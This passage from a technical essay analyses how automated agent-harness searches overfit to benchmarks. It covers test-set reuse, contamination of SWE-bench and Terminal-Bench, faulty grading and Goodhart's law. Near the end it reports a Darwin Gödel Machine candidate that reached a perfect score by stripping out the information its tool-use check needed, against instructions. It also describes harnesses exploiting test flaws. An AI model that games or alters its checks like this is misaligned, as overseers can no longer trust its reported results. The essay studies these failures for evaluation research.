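Repeating the runs removes evaluation noise from the winning harness's score, but it leaves $S - B$, the gap between its scores on the search set and on fresh tasks of the same kind. Part of that gap also comes from the winner's curse. The rest comes from adaptation, because the proposer writes later candidates in response to earlier results, and information about the particular tasks builds up in the harness.

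### Why reuse weakens a test set

Suppose that someone writes $k$ candidates before seeing any of the $n$ tasks and then tests each one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded values can stray from its expected value. Applied to all the candidates together, it gives

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The margin of error grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 5,000 tasks and 95% confidence, a single candidate's score is within 1.9 points of its true value, and the scores of 1,000 candidates are all within 3.3 points of theirs.

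This holds only if the candidates do not depend on the tasks. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain how reuse breaks that condition. Each step of an analysis may be reliable on fresh data, but that guarantee no longer applies when the step is chosen using earlier results from the same data. They illustrate this with a simulation of Freedman's paradox, in which no variable is related to the outcome. An analyst who picks the variables that look significant and then fits a regression to the same data will still find "significant" relationships.

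*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard that needs no knowledge of the subject. For example, an attacker could submit 100 sheets of random answers to 60 yes-or-no questions, keep the sheets that get at least half right, and answer each question the way most of those sheets do. The combined sheet will score about 76% on those 60 questions, and the same if graded on them again, but only 50% on new ones.

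In general, the attack's false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt simulated it on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score kept improving while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

### How the Ladder limits what leaks

One defence against overfitting is to release less information about the test set. If everything an analyst has learned from it fits into $b$ bits, the analyst could do at most $2^b$ different things next. If each of those would give a misleading result with probability at most $\beta$, the probability that any of them does is at most $2^b\beta$. Dwork and colleagues use this argument alongside a method called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the test set. When the two are close, Thresholdout reveals only that they are close.

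Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits how much participants can learn from a leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 60%, the leaderboard still shows 60% after a submission that scores 60.4%, but shows 62% after one that scores 62.3%. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, so a short record of when it rose, and to what, contains everything the participant has learned from the leaderboard.

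Blum and Hardt bound the Ladder's error by counting the possible records and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them. For $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the bound is on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 4,000 labels, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes the false gain on an ordinary leaderboard about ten times larger but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%.

Blum and Hardt also ran a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. They suggest that ordinary competitors often avoid overfitting because they in effect follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily, using the leaderboard mainly to check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one. The Ladder gives weaker protection on small test sets, where *Reducing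 overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting.

### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

Researchers reused two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so chance could explain about 1 point of the ImageNet drop.

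The pattern across models contradicts the idea that overfitting caused the drop. Newer models had been through more years of tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have inflated their scores most, and their lead should have shrunk on new images. Their lead grew instead, and the ranking hardly changed. One of the best ImageNet models led AlexNet, a much older one, by 26.4 points on the original images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all models, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

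Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original ImageNet test set. For agents, this means a lower score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. Comparing several designs on both benchmarks is more informative, because it shows whether the designs that led on the old one still lead on the new one.

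Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the contest, and the private scores determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Thirty-four of them used plain accuracy, including one with over 35,000 submissions. In those 34, the average differences between public and private scores were centred on zero, and most were within 2 points of it. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where adaptation should be strongest, any overfitting was typically worth less than a point.

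Five of the 34 had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and three had a public or private set of only 90, 100 or 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so it held far less independent information than its size suggests. SWE-bench Verified is similar, since many of its problems come from the same software project. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

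Design searches are fully automated, and automated tuning may also carry a higher risk of overfitting than human tuning. In a 2014 contest to detect signals of the Higgs boson, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

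### AI agents that search for training methods

Some evidence suggests that automated searches can reuse data safely too. Earlier AI agents that wrote machine learning programs for Kaggle competitions did worse if they searched for longer, and researchers attributed this to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the problem on 30 competitions. When agents graded their own programs on data splits of their choice, their average position on the human leaderboard fell from the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 56.3rd after 72. When a separate program graded everything on the same hidden data, their average position rose from the 71.8th percentile to the 76.0th over the same period.

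Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation. Their fix also prevented bugs and tricks in the agents' own grading, so it does not show that noise was the cause. Their evidence against overfitting is stronger. Choosing the final program by its score on the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on unseen data. They add that overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more compute.

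Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a possible explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. A good way to train a model can often be described as a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. A short description can't hold much information about particular test examples, so the method should carry over to new data.

Their eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two image classification tasks, image generation, human preferences between chatbot answers, and language modelling. On each, an agent called the explorer repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. It did not see the validation examples. Because these scores guided the search, the validation set served as a search set, in the usual terms of design search. The validation sets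 had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except in language modelling, which used 5 million tokens. A separate held-out set measured the result.

Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent compressed the explorer's method into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received this prompt, the training data and some starter code, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. All three were Claude Opus models. If the reproducer matched the explorer's score, whatever the explorer had learned from the validation set must have fitted into the prompt.

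The reproducer succeeded for 38 of the 41 new bests with either a 32-token or a 64-token prompt. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In one language modelling run, the explorer made about 30 non-standard choices, and a 16-token prompt still preserved the result, though an 8-token prompt did not. The explorer's validation and held-out scores also stayed close on all eight datasets, which is more direct evidence that it did not overfit.

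The reproduction test was fairly lenient, however. It counted a success if the explorer's score was no more than 5% better, in relative terms, than the reproducer's. Bertran and colleagues also gave reproducers an empty prompt on six datasets, and these reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. They averaged 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on census records. The best models in a related experiment reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so even an empty prompt would come within 5% of them. The successes on those two datasets, eight of the 38, are therefore weak evidence of how much the prompt conveyed. At 60% accuracy, a 5% tolerance would also allow a 3-point difference, which is about the typical advantage claimed in papers on agent design.

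In that related experiment, the explorer received one bit after each submission instead of a score. The bit showed whether the new model had beaten the best so far, which is a variant of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well on held-out data as it had with full scores, or slightly better, so feedback on which changes helped was apparently enough.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorer overfit by giving it the validation examples and telling it to maximise its validation score by any means. On some datasets they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 examples, or added wrong labels. In 38 of the 102 new best results, the validation score was now more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts matched none of these 38 and all but 6 of the other 64, so the compression test detected every overfitted result, with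 a false alarm rate of 9%.

In these runs, the explorer had typically trained its models on the validation examples, which the reproducer could not do because it had none. The test clearly detects cheating this blatant. It might miss gradual overfitting to the validation set over many rounds. Bertran and colleagues say they did not aim to model every subtle form of overuse.

### Does the reassurance apply to 60 tasks?

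Design searches usually have far fewer tasks to work with. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and holds out the other 450. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) splits Terminal-Bench into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks.

Bertran and colleagues prove a bound for one-bit feedback that shows how much the size of the set matters. Fix in advance a maximum of $T$ submissions and $K$ improvements, and a total error probability $\delta$. Before the $j$-th improvement, the explorer has seen only a string of yes and no answers. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other $j-1$ improvements can fall in $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible patterns. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every pattern, gives a margin of error for the model at the $j$-th improvement:

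$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\delta}{K}$$

They used $T = 50$, $K = 7$ and $\delta = 0.05$. For the first improvement $N_1 = 1$, and for the seventh $N_7 = \binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million. With 95% confidence, all seven margins hold at once:

| Examples or tasks | Margin at first improvement (points) | Margin at seventh improvement (points) |
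|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 | ±4.7 |
| 500 | ±7.5 | ±14.9 |
| 100 | ±16.8 | ±33.2 |
| 60 | ±21.7 | ±42.9 |

If an agent scores 60% on 60 tasks after seven improvements, the bound guarantees only that its true success rate is above about 17%, a margin of about 43 points. To shrink that margin to 3.4 points, the median advantage in the published comparisons, a search would need about 9,600 tasks.

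These are worst-case limits, not estimates of actual overfitting, so a bound of 43 points is compatible with no overfitting at all. Much of that bound comes from the small number of tasks rather than from reuse, since the same inequality gives a margin of 17.5 points for a single design fixed in advance and tested on 60 tasks. The theory therefore guarantees almost nothing about a search that uses 60 tasks, although it gives a useful guarantee for one that uses 5,000 examples.

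Hu and Tang's experiments with instructions are a better guide to what happens in practice. The gap was at least 13 points on their 16-question sets and at most 5 points on their 256-question sets, and a set of 60 tasks falls between those sizes. However, those gaps include ordinary selection luck as well as adaptation, and agents may behave differently. Tests on agents also give reason for concern. The average held-out gain in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* was zero, and *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA's gains on one group of tasks transferred weakly or negatively to new tasks.

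In Bertran and colleagues' main experiment, the explorer received at most a score, whereas the proposer in a system such as Meta-Harness reads full traces, which contain the tasks themselves. In this respect, such a search is closer to their stress test, where the explorer could look at every validation example. The bound doesn't apply to this kind of search, but it could apply to a separate validation set if the search received only one bit per candidate from it.

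### Can a long harness have a short description?

The other half of the argument depends on whether evolved harnesses are as compressible as training methods. A harness that Meta-Harness produced for ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, suggests that some are not. Ding and colleagues found that it grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed patterns for reading the benchmark's task descriptions, and it never called the language model.

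The relevant measure is the length of the shortest description from which a capable agent could rebuild the harness, rather than the length of its code. For example, "make five attempts and take the majority answer" could replace many lines of code. An agent that had never seen the benchmark could even guess parts of the ALFWorld table, such as that soap is near a sink, but it would have more trouble guessing the exact wording of the tasks.

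The theory doesn't settle this question either. Bertran and colleagues have a second bound, for models that a reproducer builds from a short prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples, it gives a margin of about 20 points. With only 60 tasks, the margin is over 100 points, which is meaningless. They acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could compress an evolved harness into a short prompt, have a fresh agent rebuild it without access to the search tasks, and run both versions repeatedly on the search set. If the rebuilt version did much worse, the original probably depended on details of those tasks.

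A simpler check for overfitting is to read the harness's code. Lee and colleagues point out that overfitting is easier to see there than in a model's weights, because a reader can spot long chains of special cases and hard-coded answers.

A harness that passed the compression test could still be fitted to its benchmark. A short description limits how much the harness can contain about particular tasks, but the harness can still exploit a flaw that all the tasks share. A rule that exploits the recurring pattern in LiveMath's correct answers, for example, fits easily into 32 tokens. The pattern also occurs outside the search set, which may help explain another of Ding and colleagues' findings. They gave Meta-Harness total scores from a separate validation set but hid the results for individual tasks, and they concluded that such signals were not enough to prevent overfitting.

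## What do contaminated or faulty benchmarks do to the choice of design?

Contamination and faulty grading contribute to $B - C$, the part of the gap that the benchmark itself causes. They lead to a bad choice of harness only if they change which candidate scores highest.

### When a wrong score still picks the right harness

Let $C(H)$ be the share of tasks that an agent with harness $H$ solves by its own work. Let $a_H$ be the probability that it passes a task it has not solved in this sense, because the tests are lenient or the model remembers the answer. Let $r_H$ be the probability that the tests reject a task it has solved. Then

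$$B(H) = (1-r_H)\,C(H) + a_H\,(1-C(H)) = a_H + (1 - a_H - r_H)\,C(H)$$

If $a$ and $r$ are the same for every candidate and add up to less than 1, the scores are wrong but still rank the harnesses correctly. With $a = r = 0.15$, harnesses that truly solve 60% and 55% of tasks score 57% and 53.5%. This shrinks the lead from 5 points to 3.5, and detecting the smaller lead takes about twice as many repeated searches.

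The ranking fails when the error rates differ between harnesses. Suppose $r$ is 0.15 for both, but $a$ is 0.10 for the better harness and 0.25 for the worse one. The better harness now scores 55% and the worse one 58%, so the search keeps the worse one.

The candidates in a design search normally run on the same model, which is a reason to expect similar errors in their scores. If the model has memorised 50 of the benchmark's answers, every candidate can benefit. But the harness controls what the model reads and how it receives its instructions, so the model may recall more of those answers under some candidates than others.

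### How answers reach the agent

Contamination happens most directly through training. SWE-bench problems come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described a test for this. For each problem, GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns, varying their instructions, its questions and the opening words of their replies. Because GPT-5 had the official fix, another model checked the strongest cases of apparent contamination to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

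All three models reproduced details of some fixes or problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall.

A harness controls the same things that GPT-5 varied, so a search that tries many prompts could find one that makes the model remember more. That would raise $a_H$ for that candidate alone, which could distort the ranking even though all the candidates use the same model. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

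The proposer may also have memorised parts of the benchmark. If it runs on a different model from the agent being tested, it may have memorised more than the agent, because memorisation varies greatly between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild public projects from a specification, measured the share of generated code that matched the original in runs of 12 tokens. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. A proposer could therefore add information to the harness that the tested model has not memorised.

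There seems to be no documented case of a proposer writing benchmark content from memory into a harness, but the conditions for it exist. For example, the proposer in Meta-Harness runs on the successor to Opus 4.5. The table of object locations in the ALFWorld harness could have come from the proposer's memory, but the search logs would have been enough to produce it. Asking a proposer to write a harness before it sees any logs would help to distinguish what comes from memory from what comes from the logs. *HarnessCompass* includes a "generalization gate" intended to keep task-specific content out of edits, wherever that content comes from.

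A proposer with web access can look up benchmark-specific designs and answers instead of having to remember them. Agentic Harness Engineering, a design search system, includes an "explore agent" that looks for harnesses other people have already tuned for the benchmark in question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* switched this component off so that any gain would come from the search itself, but did not measure how much the component had contributed. Answers to individual tasks can also become public. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two tasks because their solutions were available.

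Finally, researchers may report results on the same tasks that guided the search. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) criticized many agent benchmarks for having inadequate held-out sets or none, which let developers take shortcuts, even unintentionally. The resulting error belongs to luck and overfitting rather than to $B - C$, and it would arise even on a benchmark without faults.

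*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested harness evolution on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. When the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. With separate tasks, the changes were +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. The paper concludes that the search is prone to "severe overfitting", but with only 34 held-out tasks and two runs, the difference between a 2.1-point gain and no gain could easily be chance. A search can also avoid overfitting to the test tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) evolved its harness on an independent set of tasks and reports improvements on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and another coding benchmark, DeepSWE.

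### How much success on SWE-bench comes from memory?

An agent may be able to recall a fix when questioned without relying on it while working. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, studied both recall and reliance. They first asked models about SWE-bench Verified problems without showing them any code. Human experts revealed each description piece by piece and noted when a model produced details it had not yet received. Every model did so on more than 65% of the problems, although this includes naming the right file or function, which a model might do from general knowledge of a well-known project. On more than 18%, the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests.

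They then disguised the projects without changing how the programs behaved. They reworded the problem, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug. A class called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Software translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the usual tests could still grade the result.

Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. The largest drop was for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' success rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the problem lowered them by at most 2.0.

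The disguise might lower scores simply by making the problems harder. To check, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new ones. All 110 were created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but only weakly. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of problems the model solved by about 24%. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five problems, which chance could hide.

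The new problems in SWE-rebench may be more difficult, so the model's lower score there doesn't measure contamination either. Chen and colleagues also note that SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, another continuously updated benchmark, are still limited in size and in the kinds of problem they cover.

A model's familiarity with a project can be useful. A company that builds websites with Django benefits from a model that knows Django well, but a company whose code is private gets no such advantage. The drop in scores when projects are disguised reflects the loss of both this useful knowledge and memorized answers.

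The study also suggests that a contaminated benchmark is likely to undervalue the parts of a harness that help an agent find and understand code. For the two models whose behaviour Chen and colleagues broke down in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions under disguise went on finding and reading code or probing how it behaved. In one Django problem, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. A better file-search tool may therefore help little on SWE-bench Verified, where the model can often open the right file without searching, but much more on unfamiliar code. This is an inference, because all the experiments used one harness, mini-swe-agent.

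### What audits of the grading found

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and audited it in February 2026. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail problems with faulty tests, which made those problems more likely to be audited. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the 82 problems are 16% of the full 500. OpenAI organised all the checks it describes, and its own models compete on the benchmark.

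OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken. Five human engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before reading the automated analysis, and this review judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

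A model can pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, although only 482 to 531 were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks if 531 were sound, or at least 105 if 482 were. Tests that accept incomplete work can explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only about 30 or 69 tasks, depending on the count. To pass the others, the model must have met requirements that the prompt omitted or contradicted, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the fix, unless the reviewers were too strict in calling those tasks broken.

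Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests accept wrong work. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests for code the original tests had missed. Then they had it write plausible but wrong fixes, and added tests to catch those that still passed. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the fixes that had counted as correct for the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). The average agent's score fell by 14.6 points.

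Stricter tests can reject correct work. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 problems and found 53 whose tests required details specific to the official fix. They repaired those tests, but excluding the 53 problems instead reduces the average drop to 11.2 points. They also read 100 of the rejected fixes and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), also found wrong fixes that passed every test the developers had written.

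It is less certain how common such fixes are. The new tests lowered scores on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks by an average of 16.5 points, whereas OpenAI found weak tests to be the main problem in only 4.1% or 9.4% of tasks. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap is large enough that Yu and colleagues' estimates need an independent check.

SWE-bench Verified has some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. These faults may partly cancel out on average, leaving the average score about right. But they don't cancel out for each harness separately, so the ranking of harnesses can still be wrong.

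Terminal-Bench has had more outside scrutiny. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of 28 of its 89 tasks, which produced version 2.1. An audit by the company Z.ai had already listed 11 of the 28, and users had publicly reported others. AI auditors flagged possible faults and proposed repairs, software reran the reference solutions, and the benchmark's maintainers decided what to change.

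In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and tests did not match. Twelve depended on something external, such as a software package, that had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight allowed too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault. The release post, Terminal-Bench (2026), lists nine tasks with changed dependencies instead of 12, so the people who repaired the benchmark classified its faults inconsistently.

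The AI auditors would not have been reliable on their own. Buchanan and colleagues report that only 57% of the tasks the auditors flagged were among those the maintainers repaired, and that the auditors missed 29% of the repaired tasks. In a trial on 34 tasks from another collection, people reviewed every task and confirmed 12 of the 14 that the auditors had flagged.

### How a faulty test steers the search

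In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. If no candidate guesses the name, the task gives the search no information, and a search set of 60 tasks with ten like this effectively has 50. If some candidates guess it, they score higher because of the guess. If the logs include the test's error message, the proposer can write the name into the harness, which raises the score without helping anyone who uses the agent.

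Tests can also check for more than the problem description covers. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests check for fixes to three. A harness that tells the model to repair any related bug it notices could pass, while one that tells it to fix only the described bug would fail. In real work, many engineers would prefer an agent that fixes only what they asked for.

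A model can pass some faulty tests from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. On problems like this, a search for the best agent design would favour whichever prompt best helps the model recall such details.

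Tests that accept wrong work push the search toward shallow solutions. One Django problem involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests try only passwords that are already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. A harness that makes the model try unusual inputs would catch this error, but its score would not rise. The extra checking also takes time, so the harness may complete fewer tasks on a benchmark with a time limit. The search could then discard a step that prevents real bugs, even if no candidate is deliberately exploiting the tests.

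These effects follow from how the tests work. Nobody seems to have run the same design search with both faulty and repaired tests, which would show how often the faults change which harness is chosen.

### Which rankings survive a repair?

The available evidence comes from comparing finished agents' scores before and after a benchmark was corrected. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and corrected versions of Terminal-Bench. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means the order is identical.

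This is less reassuring for a design search because the 19 agents ran on models of very different strength, and large gaps between models keep a ranking stable. Candidates in a search share a model and often differ by only a few points. The repair also affected agents unequally. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, five are worth 5.6 points, more than the 3.4-point median margin in papers on agent design. However, candidates that share a model probably gain more equally from a repair than agents that do not.

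In Yu and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.82. The leading agent, TRAE, lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to fifth, while the second-placed agent, live-SWE-agent, lost 12.0 and took the lead. Most of the drop was common to both agents and lowered their scores without changing their order. But TRAE lost 4.6 points more than live-SWE-agent, which was enough to put it behind because it had led by only 1.4.

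Counting how many agents change rank can exaggerate the damage, though. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, lowered the same 30 agents' scores by an average of 0.7 points, yet 24 of them changed rank. Leading agents' scores are often so close that their order means little. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 29 pairs of agents near the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that the benchmark could not reliably separate the two agents in any pair.

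*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a comparison closer to a design search, because its leaderboard for the second version of Terminal-Bench includes several harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The audit recalculated their scores without the tasks it had flagged as faulty. The table shows two of these pairs alongside two from the studies above.

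| Comparison | What changed | Lead before (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE over live-SWE-agent | Stronger tests | 1.4 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini over GPT 5.1, same harness | Disguised projects | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| SageAgent over Droid, same model | Flagged tasks removed | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Droid over IndusAGI, same model | Flagged tasks removed | 8.2 | 5.6 |

The first three rows are examples of reversals, not a random sample, and luck alone could explain leads of a point or two. They are consistent with the arithmetic, which shows that a benchmark fault can easily reverse a small lead but can reverse a large one only if it affects the two designs very differently.

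Removing faulty tasks also leaves a search with fewer tasks for comparing designs. Dropping Terminal-Bench's 28 faulty tasks instead of repairing them would have left 61 and raised evaluation noise by about a fifth, assuming the dropped tasks were otherwise similar to the rest. Repairs keep the tasks but do not last, because packages and websites keep changing. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks. If a dependency broke halfway through a long search, later candidates would look worse than earlier ones unless the program also retested the earlier ones.

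## What shortcuts does a search find when it optimises a score?

A shortcut is a behaviour that raises the score without improving performance on the intended task. A design search tries many changes and keeps those that score best, so it will keep a shortcut as readily as a real improvement, and more readily if the shortcut raises the score more.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

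In the regressional variant, the score $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$, so choosing a high score also tends to select a high error, as in the winner's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, by Bayesian adjustment.

More data removes only part of the error. Suppose that the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of $s$. Their scores contain evaluation noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and also a fixed error with standard deviation $u$, which might come from a test that always rejects one harness's style of solution. If all three have normal distributions and each score is an average of $r$ runs, the real share of the winner's measured lead is

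$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + u^2 + \sigma^2/r}$$

With $s = u = 2$ points and $\sigma = 4.5$, that share is 14% after one run and stays below 50% no matter how many more runs follow.

When errors are normally distributed, the top scorer is still the best bet. Shortcuts instead produce no error in most candidates and a very large error in a few. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores are negatively correlated with the goal.

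Searching more candidates can then lead to a worse choice. Suppose that there is no evaluation noise, that true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that one candidate in 100 contains a shortcut that adds 30 points to its score. Such a candidate wins whenever it appears, which happens in 18% of searches with 20 candidates and 63% of searches with 100. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises the winner's average measured lead over a typical candidate without a shortcut from 8.5 points to 21.2, but lowers its average lead in true quality from 3.1 points to 2.2.

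In the extremal variant, score and goal are correlated over the usual range of designs, but the search finds a design outside that range. Among harnesses that pass household commands to a language model, one that wins more ALFWorld games is probably better at carrying out such commands. That relationship may not hold for the harness from Meta-Harness that never calls the model. Testing it on more games of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because it wins most of those too, but games with differently worded commands might.

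One Meta-Harness search on SWE-bench Verified illustrates the causal variant. It added a rule that warns the model that its repair is too large, and tells it to trim the code, if the repair adds at least 12 lines or deletes at least eight. Successful repairs in the search set were usually short, probably because the bugs were small, and cutting lines from a wrong repair does not correct it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar mistake with answer length. If informative answers are both longer and better, selecting for length can produce answers that are longer but no better.

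Ding and colleagues classify the patch-size rule as overfitting. With the rule disabled, the harness lost three of the 13 tasks it had gained on a set of 48. The rule may have helped on those three tasks, or the difference may be noise. Collecting more short, successful repairs would only confirm the correlation between patch size and success. Switching the rule on and off, on projects where some fixes have to be long, would show its effect.

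In the adversarial variant, another actor responds to the measure, as when people paid for dead cobras start to breed them. In agent design, that actor can be the model that writes the candidates. Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the goal of stopping agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One candidate got a perfect score without solving the problem. It removed information that the automatic check needed to detect false claims, despite instructions to leave that information alone. Adding more tasks with the same check would not have helped. The remedy is a check that candidates cannot alter and a person who reads the changes.

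A design found by a search without a loophole can still fail when one is added. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for reward settings that help a small reinforcement-learning agent solve grid puzzles, then retrained agents with the winning settings in a version of one puzzle that added a free action with an immediate reward. Their average success rate during training fell from 82.9% to 13.6%. These agents contained no language model, so the result is only an analogy, but it suggests that a harness chosen on a sound benchmark could still fail where a shortcut is available.

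### How much of a large gain fits in one sentence?

Zeng and colleagues audited the largest reported gains on 12 benchmarks with three models to find out where gains of 10 to 40 points come from. They used prompts and skill files from the developers of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, as well as files from their own searches. A language model flagged instructions that might account for each gain, and the researchers checked them by hand. For each benchmark they tested, they wrote the most likely instruction as a single rule and added it to the original prompt, without revising it after seeing the results. Across the 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points and a rule to test, the rule alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

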